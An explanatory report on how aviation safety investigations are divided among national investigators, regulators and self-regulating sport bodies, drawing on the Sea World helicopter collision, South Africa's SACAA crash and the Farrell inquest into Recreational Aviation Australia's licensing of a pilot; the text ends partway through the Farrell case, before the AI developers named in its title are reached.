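# Who investigates safety incidents: national investigators, self-regulators and AI developers

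## What a safety investigation is and who can carry it out

A safety investigation looks for the causes of an accident or near miss to help prevent another. It normally ends with a published explanation and recommendations. In aviation, this work usually falls to a national investigator, a state body separate from the regulator that writes and enforces the safety rules. Examples are the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) traces the agency's origins to an Act of 1926. In other industries, and in some parts of aviation, the investigator is an industry body or the company whose aircraft, plant or AI system failed.

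### One collision and the inquiries after it

On 2 January 2023, two sightseeing helicopters collided 130 feet above the water beside the Sea World theme park on Australia's Gold Coast. One had just taken off, and the other was coming in to land at a pad about 220 metres from the first one's. The departing helicopter broke up and fell onto a sandbar, killing its pilot and three passengers. The collision shattered the front of the other helicopter's cabin, but its pilot managed to land beside the wreckage. Nine people survived with injuries.

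Six kinds of inquiry can follow an accident like this in Australia:

| Inquiry | Purpose | Evidence available by compulsion | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation, by the ATSB | Preventing a repeat | Answers on oath, documents, wreckage, entry to the site without a warrant | A full report, without names unless the person consents |
| Regulatory enforcement, by the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) | Making operators keep the rules | Records and inspections that aviation law entitles the regulator to demand | Decisions and penalties, less often the evidence |
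| Police inquiry | Deciding whether to charge someone | Material under warrant; a suspect may stay silent | Little before a trial |
| Inquest, a public court hearing before a coroner | Establishing how people died and suggesting prevention | Witnesses and documents, by summons | Hearings and findings, with names |
| Civil claim | Compensation | Documents and witnesses, through the court | A judgment, or often nothing if the parties settle |
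| The operator's internal review | Repairing the company's own practice | Only what staff and contractors owe the company | Whatever the company chooses |

The safety investigation took 27 months. The ATSB, in *Midair collision involving Eurocopter EC130 B4, VH-XH9, and Eurocopter EC130 B4, VH-XKQ* (2025), concluded that a radio fault unknown to either pilot had probably stopped the departing pilot's call from going out. The ground crew's all-clear was out of date by the time he lifted off. The incoming pilot had seen the other helicopter on its pad and was waiting for a call before treating it as traffic. Earlier decisions by the operator, Sea World Helicopters, contributed to these events. Its changes to its pads, facilities and aircraft had made two flight paths cross, and nobody had worked out how that affected the older safeguards.

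The company had meanwhile reviewed its own procedures. It put trained traffic advisers on the pads, fitted strobe lights, painted the rotor blades in a high-visibility scheme and required a second radio call on final approach. The ATSB counted 11 safety issues within the company and judged that 4 of them remained open after these changes. The four concerned management: designing out points where flight paths cross, setting objectives for aviation safety, checking how a change in one part of the business affects the rest, and treating the arrival of extra helicopters as a change. This is a single case, and the ATSB did not explain why those four remained open, but a company reviewing itself could plausibly improve its equipment and procedures before it addressed problems in its own management.

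As a rule-maker, CASA reviewed the surrounding airspace, took 87 submissions and issued new guidance on helipads that stand close together. Enforcement is narrower, since it determines whether an operator broke a rule. A safety investigation can find many problems even when no rule was broken. Sea World Helicopters maintained that it had been a compliant organisation exceeding the regulatory minimum, as Meacham and Barton reported in *Fatal chopper crash was 'accident waiting to happen'*. If the company was right, an enforcement inquiry could have found no breach and closed while the flight paths still crossed.

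Queensland police, working partly for the coroner, recovered both wrecks from the sandbar and took them to a secure facility, where the ATSB examined them. The coroner, Carol Lee, set out to examine 11 issues, according to InDaily Qld's *Inquest to begin into deadly Sea World crash* (2025). RNZ (2025) mentioned pilot training and passenger briefings among the questions before her. An inquest can continue after the safety investigators have finished. In January 2026, nine months after the ATSB's final report, the coroner learned of a new witness on drug use by pilots and postponed the remaining hearings until July to hear him, according to InDaily Qld's *Deadly Sea World chopper crash inquest set to resume* (2026). An expert panel had been unable to tell her conclusively how far cocaine would have affected the dead pilot's flying. A toxicologist thought the after-effects of cocaine, alcohol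 and little sleep had likely impaired him, Martinich reported in *Sea World crash families tell of 'loss beyond measure'*. The hearings were spread over 15 months, and when they closed, several months of written submissions were still to come.

Inquests are separate from prosecutions and disciplinary action, though one can lead to the other. After six children died in a jumping-castle accident in Tasmania, a court cleared the castle's operator of workplace-safety offences in 2025, and the inquest into the deaths began only in September 2026, according to New Idea's *Like nothing I'd seen*. In another case, *Psychiatrist of Bondi attacker referred to Health Ombudsman* (Shiel, 2026) described a coroner in New South Wales who criticised a doctor's care of a patient and referred the doctor to a health regulator.

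Meacham and Barton reported that victims and witnesses of the Sea World collision had also lodged civil claims in the Brisbane Supreme Court for up to A$925,000 a person.

### Why safety investigators do not assign blame

The ATSB does not punish anyone, but it has strong investigative powers. Under the *Transport Safety Investigation Act 2003*, it can order a person to attend and answer questions on oath, and refusing is an offence. People must answer even if the answer might incriminate them, but neither the answer nor any evidence found because of it can be used against them in a civil or criminal case, except in a prosecution for answering falsely.

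A no-blame investigation, which seeks causes and safety lessons and does not decide fault or liability, depends on that exchange. A mechanic who forgot to tighten a bolt has to say so, but can do so without giving a prosecutor the evidence needed for a case. The investigators then learn about the bolt as well as the checklist and the length of the shift.

Several other rules in the Act protect the same exchange. An ATSB employee who discloses a witness statement without authority risks two years in prison. An employer cannot discipline a worker on the basis of a cockpit recording. Nobody can put the ATSB's report in evidence in an ordinary civil or criminal trial, so the Sea World claimants have to prove their case from other material, although their lawyers can use the report to work out where to look. Coroners, however, can receive the report as evidence and ask the ATSB for physical items.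 A coroner can also examine a cockpit recording in private and lift its protection, if the information is relevant, unavailable elsewhere and important enough to outweigh the harm to future investigations. These are the rules as they stood in 2016; the section headings are the same in the Federal Register of Legislation's compilation of March 2024.

A safety investigation can still lead people to assign blame, to some degree. Investigators have to publish enough facts to support their findings, and the Act expressly accepts that others may draw conclusions about fault from the report. The ATSB's report on the collision identifies the two pilots only by their helicopters' registrations, but anyone who followed the inquest in the newspapers can name them.

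The larger drawback is that the investigator cannot compel anyone to act. In its budget statement of May 2026, *Entity resources and planned performance*, the ATSB states that it cannot apportion blame or help determine liability, and that it "does not have powers to force operators, manufacturers or regulators" to act. It relies on influence. The Act does give it one power: whoever receives a formal recommendation may lawfully refuse it, but must reply in writing within 90 days, either accepting it and describing the planned action or giving reasons for refusing. Failing to reply is an offence. The bureau aims for 65% of the safety issues it raises to be acted on within a year and 85% within two, so it expects some to stay open.

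The investigator is kept separate from the regulator for a different reason, which is that the regulator's own actions may help explain the accident. CASA had renewed Sea World Helicopters' operating certificate for five years in July 2022, six months before the collision, so in an inquiry it would partly have been investigating itself. The ATSB listed regulatory surveillance of the operator among the things it would review. Whether it looked hard enough is open to dispute. Peter Carter, a lawyer whose firm represents claimants, told Meacham and Barton that the bureau had "downplayed the failings of CASA". His work for claimants gives him an interest in the matter, but his complaint fairly illustrates that legal separation allows a critical finding without guaranteeing one.

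The separation is fairly strict in Australia. A minister appoints the ATSB's commissioners and can order it to open an investigation, but nobody can tell it how to run one or what to write. The separation is a little less strict in the United States, where the NTSB also hears appeals against enforcement actions by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, though it does not bring those actions itself.

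### Three arrangements

National investigators take on accidents like the one at Sea World, but the state hands many others to another body or does not investigate them. A delegated investigation is one that another body carries out, whether by law, by agreement or because the state declined the case. It matters a great deal whether the state keeps control of a delegated investigation, so there are three arrangements to compare: the state investigates, another body investigates under state direction, or another body investigates alone.

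The main arguments for state investigation are independence and legal power. The ATSB had no share in Sea World Helicopters' profits, played no part in licensing it, and could compel people to talk. The drawbacks are that state investigations cost money and take time, and their staff have to cover many kinds of machine.

Under state direction, people from another body do some or all of the work while the national investigator sets the terms. Australian rail has a mild version, in which investigators employed by Victoria and New South Wales supply services to the ATSB. The Act places employees lent by the states under the direction of the bureau's chief executive. Those lenders are public bodies, but in other industries a company or a hospital may do the work. The national investigator may also have a takeover power, which is the legal right to take over an investigation that someone else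 has begun. State direction gives the state local knowledge and extra staff while leaving it the final decision. It works only if someone at the national investigator has time to read and question the work sent back.

In Australian recreational flying, a sport aviation body may be the only investigator of an accident. According to the ATSB's *Aviation safety investigation in Australia*, the bureau does not investigate most accidents to recreational and sport aircraft, and sport aviation bodies may investigate accidents to their members' aircraft. The ATSB may help with technical work, such as examining metal parts or recovering data, if these bodies ask and it has the resources. Some of them are self-regulators, which are membership organisations that perform regulatory functions for their own sector under state approval. Australian aviation law calls them self-administering organisations.

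Letting such a body investigate has several advantages. Its people know the aircraft, they may live near the airfield, pilots may talk to them more readily than to an official, and the state saves the expense. Speed also matters because evidence disappears. At Sea World, the tide partly covered one of the wrecks within about three hours. But being close to the accident doesn't guarantee that the evidence will be collected. The company's own drug and alcohol plan required it to test the surviving pilot within 32 hours, but it never did because it mistakenly believed that the hospital had done so.

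A body investigating alone also lacks the ATSB's statutory powers, including the power to compel answers and the protection that goes with it. It may have to examine its own conduct, as in the Farrell case, where an Australian self-regulator investigated a death in which its own licensing decision was a central issue.

### Three ways an investigation can fail

Safety investigations can lack independence, resources or coverage, and each of these faults can occur without the others. Critics often say "not independent" when they mean that an investigation was superficial or never took place.

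Suppose a country has a national aviation investigator and a ballooning association that licenses balloon pilots. Suppose also that the association investigates every balloon crash, and has plenty of money, ten engineers and a good laboratory. After a fatal crash, its chief examiner leads the investigation. He had passed the dead pilot as fit to fly, so he has a reason not to examine whether the pilot should have been licensed.

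The national investigator has no ties to the association, but if it took over all the balloon crashes, it could assign them to one inspector with no laboratory. If he only read the pilot's logbook before closing each file, he would be independent and cover every crash on the list, yet he would not find a cracked burner valve.

In a third version the national investigator is independent and well funded, but its governing law covers powered aircraft only, and no law obliges the association to investigate anything. A balloon comes down on a road and kills three people. The police establish that nobody committed a crime, and that is the end of it. This is a coverage gap, a class of serious occurrences that no competent investigator examines. ("Occurrence" is the trade's word for any reported accident, incident or near miss, whether or not anyone investigates it.)

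In practice, one of these faults can lead to another. A national investigator short of money will usually practise selective investigation, taking only the occurrences likely to bring the most safety benefit. This leaves a coverage gap unless another competent body investigates the rest. The ATSB gives passenger flights top priority and ranks recreational flying much lower, though it still wants every occurrence reported for its records.

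It is useful to distinguish these faults because they need different remedies. A bigger budget would not remove the conflict of interest of the examiner who passed the dead pilot, and strict independence would not give the lone inspector a laboratory. Fixing one fault can also cause another. If the state bars the association from investigating its own members' crashes but gives the national investigator no extra staff to take them on, the conflict of interest ends but nobody investigates those crashes.

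## How aviation divides investigations between the state and others

The international rules on who investigates an air accident are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, a treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, first adopted these standards in 1951. The current edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), took effect in November 2024. Countries add their own laws, which differ considerably on small aircraft.

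### What Annex 13 requires

When an accident happens on a state's territory, that state must open and take responsibility for an investigation. ICAO counts an event as an accident if someone dies or is seriously injured, if the aircraft has damage that would normally need major repair, or if the aircraft goes missing. The aircraft's weight makes no difference, so a two-seater that flips over on landing counts if the damage is bad enough.

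ICAO requires an investigation of a serious incident, which is an event that very nearly became an accident, only if the aircraft's maximum mass is over 2,250 kg, roughly twice that of a common four-seat Cessna. For lighter aircraft, it only recommends one. From 26 November 2026, Annex 13 will also cover remotely piloted aircraft that have an airworthiness certificate or an authorised operator, which excludes hobby drones.

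The investigating authority must be independent of "State aviation authorities and other entities that could interfere" with its objectivity. ICAO made having a separate authority a standard only in 2016, 65 years after it first adopted the annex, and some countries have been slow to follow. In 2026, South Africa's accident investigators were still part of its regulator.

A state may delegate all or part of an investigation to another state or to a regional investigation organisation, if both sides agree. Associations, airlines and manufacturers are not listed as possible recipients. ICAO suggests delegating when the other body is better placed to do the work, or when the first state lacks the resources or skill. A state that delegates a whole investigation normally signs a formal agreement, and the recipient then runs the investigation and issues the final report. A state that delegates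 only part usually stays in charge. In either case, the delegating state keeps its obligation under the annex.

Annex 13 also covers cases where the state responsible for investigating fails to do so. The country that registered the aircraft can ask in writing to take over the investigation, and if it gets no reply within 30 days, it should investigate with whatever information is available. It doesn't necessarily gain the right to visit the site or examine the wreckage, so an uncooperative state can still keep it from learning much.

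On a strict reading, then, every country should investigate every light-aircraft crash that kills someone, and should never leave one entirely to a flying association. In practice, though, the authority decides how far to take each investigation based on the lessons it expects to draw, so a short telephone inquiry may be enough. It can also call on technical experts from anywhere. And under the Chicago Convention, a state can notify ICAO that its practice differs from a standard.

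### The narrower duty in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) turned much of this into binding law, and a 2018 amendment set the current division of cases. National investigators must examine every accident and serious incident involving an aircraft covered by the EU's general law on aviation safety, with two exceptions. They may decline a case if the aircraft weighs 2,250 kg or less and nobody died or was seriously injured. They may also decline drone accidents that injured nobody if the drone needs no certificate or declaration.

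The general safety law leaves many microlights, home-built machines and historic aircraft to national rules. An investigator may look into accidents involving these aircraft if it expects to learn something, but EU law doesn't require it to.

| Event | Annex 13 | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident to an airliner | Must investigate | Must investigate |
| Two-seater under the EU safety law, wrecked, occupants unhurt | Must investigate | May decline |
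| Two-seater under the EU safety law, pilot killed | Must investigate | Must investigate |
| Two-seater under the EU safety law, near miss with no damage | Should investigate | May decline |
| Microlight outside the EU safety law, pilot killed | Must investigate | National choice |

The exception is a form of selective investigation. The European Union explained in the preamble that the scope of investigations should depend on what can be learned and on using investigators cost-efficiently. That is sensible, but injuries are only a rough guide to what can be learned. A split fuel line may leave a pilot unhurt above a flat field but kill him above a forest. ICAO similarly notes that an accident and a serious incident differ only in their result.

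The EU went into more detail than ICAO on independence. A national investigator may not take instructions from anybody, and must be functionally independent of the authorities that license pilots, certify aircraft and control traffic, and of anyone else whose interests might conflict with its work. Member states must also give it a budget and access to facilities, including hangars for storing wreckage, and it must have at least one person available who could lead the inquiry into a major crash. That last requirement is low, since a country could meet it with a single senior investigator and still have nobody free for a fatal glider accident the same week.

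The regulation lets one national investigator delegate a case to another. It also refers to investigations "conducted or supervised" by the national investigator, which leaves some scope for others to do the work under that investigator's control. Regulators may take part as advisers, if they have no conflict of interest. They can visit the scene, examine the wreckage and suggest questions for witnesses, but they have no right to join in reading cockpit voice recordings or determining the causes.

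### Light and sport aircraft in Australia and Britain

In Australia, who investigates a fatal light-aircraft accident depends largely on the aircraft's registration. The ATSB "endeavours" to investigate every fatal accident involving a powered aircraft on CASA's national register, whose marks begin with VH, depending on its resources and what it expects to learn. It investigates accidents involving unpowered gliders or aircraft not on CASA's register only in exceptional cases, where the accident might reveal a wider safety problem.

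This rule is useful because an official can apply it within minutes, from the letters on the fuselage, before anyone knows what went wrong. But owners of some light two-seaters can choose between the national register and a self-regulator's, so two aircraft of the same design could have fatal crashes because of the same fault, and the ATSB might investigate only one. The exception for wider safety issues is meant to catch such cases, but the bureau has to recognise a wider issue at the start, when it may have little more than a phone call to go on. The rule has left some fatal crashes without a specialist investigator.

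Sport bodies that do investigate can get some training. The ATSB teaches a graduate certificate in safety investigation jointly with RMIT University in Melbourne, and representatives of recreational aviation organisations can attend.

Britain kept the EU regulation in amended form after it left the Union, and its national investigator is the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). Each air sport there has its own arrangement, and gliding has the most formal one. In a June 2015 protocol, the British Gliding Association (BGA, 2015) stated that the AAIB investigated all fatal gliding accidents and delegated the others to the association under a memorandum of understanding. The later protocol (BGA, 2017) also allows the AAIB to investigate any other accident it chooses. The state therefore has something close to a power to take over investigations, and British gliding is a fairly clear case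 of delegation in which the state keeps the most serious accidents.

Most of the delegated cases stay with the gliding club, which investigates and makes recommendations to itself. The association investigates a smaller number itself, such as those that endangered a third party. Under the 2017 protocol, the association's staff must tell the chairman of its safety committee about every accident that involves a third party, a pilot under 18 or somebody on a trial lesson. These people either didn't choose the risk or couldn't judge it well, so it is reasonable to move their cases away from the club.

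The argument for leaving this work to glider pilots is that they already know what causes most gliding accidents. According to the BGA, 95% of the potentially fatal accidents of recent years came from a short list of causes, including stalls and spins, collisions, flying into high ground, gliders not fully rigged, upsets on the winch or behind the tug, and poor decisions, training or supervision. A gliding instructor will recognise those faster than an airliner specialist would. The risk is that an investigator who expects these causes will fit the next crash to one of them. The list also includes poor training and supervision, which are the clubs' responsibility. The association's investigators have had some outside contact through an annual training day for volunteers, which the BGA said was run by a member of the AAIB's staff.

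The AAIB may once have delegated some fatal gliding accidents to the association. In a forum post in *Glider Pilots of PPRuNe*, chrisN (2009) recalled that it had stopped doing so two or three years earlier, partly to satisfy coroners that gliding deaths received the same professional treatment as others. This is one person's recollection, which no official source confirms, but it is consistent with the later protocols. Fatal accidents to microlights, which carry ordinary British registrations, also normally stay with the AAIB.

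In parachuting, by contrast, the sport's own organisation investigates deaths. ICAO's definition of an accident covers people hurt in an aircraft, by contact with it or by its jet blast, so it probably leaves out a skydiver whose canopy fails after a safe jump. Under British Skydiving's *Board Panel of Inquiry Procedure* (2024), a board of at least two people gathers documents, interviews witnesses and may visit the site. Its members are the organisation's senior safety officials, the chair or vice-chair of its Safety and Training Committee, or instructor examiners whom those officials nominate. The procedure calls for an "unbiased and impartial investigation" but doesn't reserve a seat for anyone from outside, and an examiner could end up judging training that colleagues had designed or approved.

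The state relies on these boards. After one fatal accident, British Skydiving announced that its report would go to its own safety committee and to the coroner, the police and the British regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). In another case a student and her instructor died on a tandem jump, and witnesses said the parachute had failed to open. The coroner paused the inquest, which is meant to be independent of the sport, to wait for the board's report, which could take months, according to Stewarts, a law firm following the inquiry.

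The same thing happened at the regulator after the death of Shaun Crossfield, a paramotor pilot, who flew a paraglider with an engine on his back. Coroners in England and Wales can send a report to anyone in a position to prevent similar deaths. In *Shaun Crossfield*, Brocklehurst (2024) reported her concern that nobody had to inspect or license this kind of equipment. The Civil Aviation Authority (2024) replied that it had taken no part in the inquest and had no access to the evidence. To decide whether the sport needed more regulation, it had used the coroner's report and information from the sport's own association, the British Hang Gliding and Paragliding Association, including the association's accident report.

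None of this shows that the association's report is wrong, and Brocklehurst's stated concern was the equipment, not the investigator. It is hard to find a coroner's report that objects to the delegation itself. Coroners may regard the associations as the people able to act. Nieto (2020) addressed the *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* on Michael Bostock's death to the chair of the same paragliding association.

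Coroners have a legal reason to treat a sport body's report differently from an AAIB report. In a 2016 case about an inquest in Norfolk, a High Court judge held that there was no public interest in repeating an investigation unnecessarily, and cited the AAIB's independence and expertise. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance for coroners, *Investigations involving the AIBs*, repeats this. A gliding or skydiving association may well match the AAIB's expertise in its own sport, but it can't claim the same independence, so a coroner has more reason to test its findings.

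### The United States: every accident, with help

American law requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, fatal or not, including those involving light or sport aircraft. Congress placed the agency inside the Department of Transportation in 1967. It removed the agency in 1974 because the department also regulated transport.

The NTSB has a small staff for the number of accidents it must investigate. In June 2025 it had 412 employees for all kinds of transport, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025), and about US$39 million of its US$145 million budget was for aviation safety. In 2025 it issued 1,357 aviation reports, but its staff traveled to only 166 domestic aviation accidents. These figures cover somewhat different accidents, since a report can appear a year or more after the crash, but they suggest that investigators travel to about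 one accident in eight. All 39 new aviation safety recommendations that year came from six of the reports. So the United States also selects among accidents, by varying how deeply it investigates them. Even a thin report gives researchers a record of the accident that they would not have without an investigation.

The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), does some of the work on site. After many light-aircraft accidents in which nobody died, an FAA inspector from a nearby office examines the wreck, talks to the pilot and sends the facts to the NTSB, which determines the probable cause. This saves the NTSB a great deal of travel, but it means the NTSB may have to judge the FAA on evidence the FAA collected. Pilots may also be less frank with an inspector whose agency could suspend their licences.

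For larger accidents, the NTSB uses the party system. It invites organisations whose products, staff or services were involved, and which have useful technical knowledge, to become parties to the investigation. Typical parties might include the airline, the aircraft and engine manufacturers and the pilots' union. The FAA has a legal right to join. Each party supplies specialists, who work in groups on matters such as engines, structures or maintenance records. An NTSB investigator leads each group, and everyone answers to the NTSB investigator in charge. Lawyers, insurers and people who represent claimants may not take part. The parties help to establish the facts and can submit their own proposed findings at the end, but they have no vote on the probable cause.

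One objection is that parties have an interest in the result. A manufacturer may face hundreds of millions of dollars in claims, and its engineers are present when the group decides which parts to test first. They learn the facts early, while the families' experts must wait for the public record. An engineer could affect an inquiry without lying by not mentioning a useful test, and an investigator who knew the design less well might not notice.

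The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied the party system for the NTSB and published its results around the end of 1999. It took the conflict of interest seriously because the companies most able to help are often the ones the families will sue. It also found that the NTSB's staff were overworked and relied heavily on the parties' knowledge. RAND recommended that the NTSB strengthen its own staff and draw more on independent specialists, such as those in universities and government laboratories, but did not propose abolishing the party system.

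The NTSB answers the objection by saying that it keeps control. It chooses all the parties except the FAA, can remove them, and alone analyses the evidence and determines the cause. It also needs them, because nobody else knows a new aircraft as well as the people who designed it, and a manufacturer that learns of a defect in the first week can warn other operators at once. The parties also check each other to some extent, since an airline and a manufacturer each have good reason to point out the other's mistakes. That check is weaker when all the parties would prefer the same finding, such as an error by a pilot who died.

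The system is still in use, and the investigation of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 tested it recently. In January 2024 a panel filling an unused exit came off the Boeing 737 in flight. The NTSB found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. It gave the cause as Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory staff, and named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor. Boeing and the FAA were both parties. During the inquiry the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the material investigators produced, as a penalty for giving journalists information about the investigation without permission. A party evidently can't always steer the finding away from itself. But missing bolts are unusually plain evidence and the case drew enormous public attention, so a subtle design fault in a less famous accident would be a harder test.

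### South Africa and the regulator's own crash

On 23 January 2020, a Cessna Citation took off from George Airport in South Africa to calibrate the airport's navigation systems. It crashed soon afterwards, killing the three people on board. The South African Civil Aviation Authority (SACAA), the national regulator, owned the aircraft and employed all three. The country's accident investigators worked in a division of the same authority.

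People in the industry objected at once that SACAA could not investigate itself. The transport minister, Fikile Mbalula, replied that the division answered to his department and not to SACAA, according to the Cape Times' *Assurance SACAA plane crash probe near George 'won't be compromised'*. The Citizen's *SA flying on wing and a prayer* reports that SACAA's initial report attributed the crash to pilot error, that the families pressed for an independent investigation, and that Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau took on the case at South Africa's request. Annex 13 allows a state to delegate an investigation in this way.

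Ethiopian investigators reported in January 2022 that the crew had lost control after the aircraft entered an unusual attitude in cloud among mountains. They also found faults in the regulator's own flying unit, listed in The Citizen's *Creecy seeks fresh inquest into fatal 2020 private jet crash near George*. The unit had missed a required annual inspection of the flight data recorder, which made the certificate of airworthiness invalid, and the recorder did not capture nine mandatory measurements. The aircraft had returned to service six days before the crash, after a serious engine incident, with no record of the inspection required beforehand. The investigators recommended that South Africa make its accident investigators independent of the aviation authorities.

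SACAA rejected the report, citing "gross mistakes and inaccurate references". It hasn't told The Citizen what the mistakes were, so the complaint is hard to judge. The families also objected, because they did not accept pilot error as the only explanation. A SACAA spokesman said both sides had successfully appealed against the report's contents. An unnamed source told the newspaper that there was no formal appeal process, and that the families had only taken part in a consultation with a judge and still did not know the outcome years later. The current minister, Barbara Creecy, has asked for a judicial inquest to determine whether anyone should be held accountable. SACAA's head, Poppy Khoza, has confirmed that an inquest into the deaths will be held.

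Handing the case to Ethiopia removed the most direct conflict of interest and produced findings that SACAA's initial report had lacked, but it did not give those findings any force in South Africa. ICAO nonetheless favours this kind of solution. On 27 March 2026 its council approved an amendment to Annex 13 with guidance for cases where an actual or perceived conflict of interest could undermine confidence in the result. ICAO suggests that a state could delegate the investigation to another state or a regional organisation, invite outside observers, and publish verified facts promptly. ICAO made the change mainly in response to crashes where sabotage or an attack was suspected, and it applies from November 2028.

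South Africa has gazetted amendments to its Civil Aviation Act that provide for separating accident investigation from SACAA, Khoza announced in The Citizen's *SA aviation deaths up despite safety oversight rank*. The country had scored 94.99% in ICAO's assessment of safety oversight, seventh in the world, while its investigators were still part of the regulator, so a high overall score evidently does not mean that a country meets every standard.

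Separation could also affect which events get investigated. In February 2021 a South African Airways Airbus flying to Brussels to collect Covid vaccines allegedly came close to stalling just after take-off, before its automatic protection intervened. The airline did not report the event within the required 72 hours. SACAA later said it would never publish a report, because the event had not been classified or investigated as a serious incident, according to The Citizen. An independent body might have classified it differently, but only if it had the authority to do so and had heard about the event in time.

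Most fatal accidents that the separated investigators handle probably involve small aircraft. South Africa has had no fatal accident in scheduled commercial flying for nearly 40 years. In private flying, flight training and similar work, fatal accidents rose from 4 to 17 in the 2025–26 financial year, and 24 people died.

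## The Farrell inquest and the conflict of interest in self-investigation

South Africa's regulator employed both the crew who died and the investigators, so the conflict of interest was obvious on the first day. A similar conflict in Australian recreational aviation took more than 16 months to become fully clear.

Mathew Farrell, 42, died on 18 September 2022 when his two-seat Jabiru crashed in mountains at Lucyvale, north-east Victoria. He held a pilot certificate from Recreational Aviation Australia (RAAus), a self-regulator with about 10,000 members and 3,000 registered aircraft. RAAus also helped the police investigate the crash. The Victorian coroner Lawrie found in *Inquest into the Death of Mathew Martin Farrell* (2025) that RAAus should not have issued the certificate in the way it did, and that it later hid its own doubts from the court. Coroners make such findings on the balance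 of probabilities, and the findings are not convictions.

### The flight

Farrell was flying alone from Mount Beauty to Wollongong, on the coast, to visit his fiancée's injured father. Neither he nor the aircraft was equipped for flight in cloud, and the forecast was for low cloud, rain and snow showers. A pilot at the airfield was surprised to see him take off. Another heard the engine from nearby but thought he must have misidentified the sound, because he believed nobody would be flying in that weather.

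The immediate cause was fairly easy to establish, even though the aircraft carried no flight recorder and radar did not track it. The ATSB did not attend the site, in line with its policy on recreational aircraft, but it extracted the flight path from a portable GPS unit. A licensed engineer took the engine apart and concluded that it had been producing power at impact. The court retained an airline captain with a degree specialising in human factors, who compared the GPS track with the weather and the aircraft's stalling speeds. He concluded that Farrell had probably flown into cloud, collected ice on the wings, become disoriented and lost control a few minutes before the crash. RAAus's own expert, also an airline captain, agreed that the forecast ruled out visual flight over most of the route.

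Farrell's decision to set off was much harder to explain. RAAus's expert thought it reckless and out of character, and doubted that any training could have prevented it. The coroner wanted to know what training Farrell had received and how RAAus had come to approve him for such a flight.

### How RAAus came to certify him

Farrell had 257.5 hours of paragliding experience, but he started training in powered aircraft only in October 2021. RAAus's flight operations manual set minimum hours for each permission, and Farrell's powered flying fell short of them:

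| Permission | Minimum in the manual | Farrell's record |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot certificate, standard route | 20 hours of flying training, 5 as pilot in command | 14.7 hours, 3.6 of them solo |
| Cross-country flying | 10 hours of navigation training with an instructor and 2 solo | 9.8 hours in all, 2.4 of them solo |
| Carrying a passenger | 10 hours as pilot in command of an aeroplane | Fewer than 10, and nobody had applied for it |
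| Human factors (judgement, stress, decision-making) | A course and examination, or written proof of an equivalent | A box ticked by his instructor |

RAAus counted his paragliding experience to make up the difference. Under the manual, a "converting" pilot could count some earlier experience, including hours flown in "an aeroplane other than a recreational aeroplane". The head of flight operations, the RAAus official responsible for pilot training and certificates, told the court that anything that gets you off the ground is an aeroplane. A CASA witness replied that the word means a powered machine with fixed wings, and that he had never heard anyone call a paraglider an aeroplane in his 34 years in aviation. The coroner agreed with CASA, adding that the manual's list of particular kinds of qualifying aircraft would have been pointless if everything that flew qualified.

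The training was also very compressed. The coroner accepted as reasonable a reading of the instructor's records in which Farrell reached certificate standard in 18 items, including stalls, forced landings and crosswind landings, in 3.3 hours on his first day. The court's expert said a student could rush through the exercises in that time but would absorb nothing. RAAus's expert thought such progress "not impossible", though he had never had a student who managed it.

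The cross-country endorsement mattered most, because Farrell could not lawfully have attempted the flight without it. The head of flight operations refused it on 20 May 2022, noting that she would expect more training for someone unfamiliar with using a rudder and navigating a powered aircraft. She granted it on 9 June, although she later conceded that she was in no better position to judge the application than when she had refused it. She told the court that she had relied on his paragliding logbook, but it did not reach her until 15 June.

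Farrell might have flown even if he had been properly trained. He was about five hours short of the standard minimum, and many pilots with far more experience have flown into cloud by mistake. The coroner made the more modest argument that minimum hours teach a novice not to get ahead of himself, and that human factors training covers the kind of bad decision that killed Farrell. An instructor who professed "total confidence" in his navigation anywhere in Australia had probably made an overconfident man more so. We can reasonably call the licensing decision a likely contributing cause, and an investigator would have had to examine it in any case.

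### What RAAus knew, and when

Two RAAus officials, a technical manager and the head of flight operations, reached the wreck on the afternoon of 20 September to advise the police. The head of flight operations was leading the investigation for RAAus and had granted the cross-country endorsement three months earlier.

On 29 September she received an email from the safety manager of the Sports Aviation Federation of Australia, the body that had certified Farrell as a paraglider pilot. He described Farrell as someone who dismissed warnings and thought only one step ahead. He attached three incident reports and correspondence about an instructor who had refused to sign Farrell off for the federation's highest qualification. She forwarded the email to colleagues the same day. The email was useful evidence about why a pilot might take off into bad weather. It was also relevant to RAAus's own decision,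 since RAAus had treated Farrell's paragliding as a reason to require less training.

Before 9 am on 21 October, she telephoned the chief executive. According to his file note, she told him that she might have issued the certificate by mistake, in breach of the manual, and that she had hardly slept. He spent the day getting legal advice, dealing with insurance, considering whether RAAus had to notify CASA, and finding a new lead investigator. He put her on a week's special leave. RAAus's head of training development took over her job and, by mid-afternoon, had written an analysis of the manual. He concluded that RAAus had issued Farrell's certificate in error, along with that of another former paraglider pilot. He recommended suspending the other pilot for seven days and auditing all similar conversions. The board met that evening.

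Farrell's partner, a paraglider pilot who was training for a private licence, signed a statement on the same day. She questioned his hours, his endorsements and the use of his paragliding experience, and objected to RAAus investigating itself and its own pilots and instructors. She did not know that RAAus's head of training development had just reached much the same view about the certificate.

On 24 October the head of training development took part in a call with the chair, the chief executive and RAAus's lawyer. His diary note of the call includes "Cease investigation Lucyvale", "no CASA" and "Nothing to be written or discussed". The first of these could be fairly innocent, since an organisation with a conflict of interest ought to stop investigating. Lawyers also often tell clients who may be sued to stop writing about the case. But RAAus didn't tell the police that it was stepping aside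 until a month later. The day after the call, the chief executive decided that the other pilot qualified after all and ordered an end to his suspension.

RAAus withdrew on 24 November. The chief executive told the police that the family had made "unfounded comments" about Farrell's certificate and training, which put RAAus in a potential conflict of interest. He promised to keep cooperating but did not mention that a senior colleague had agreed with the family in writing five weeks earlier.

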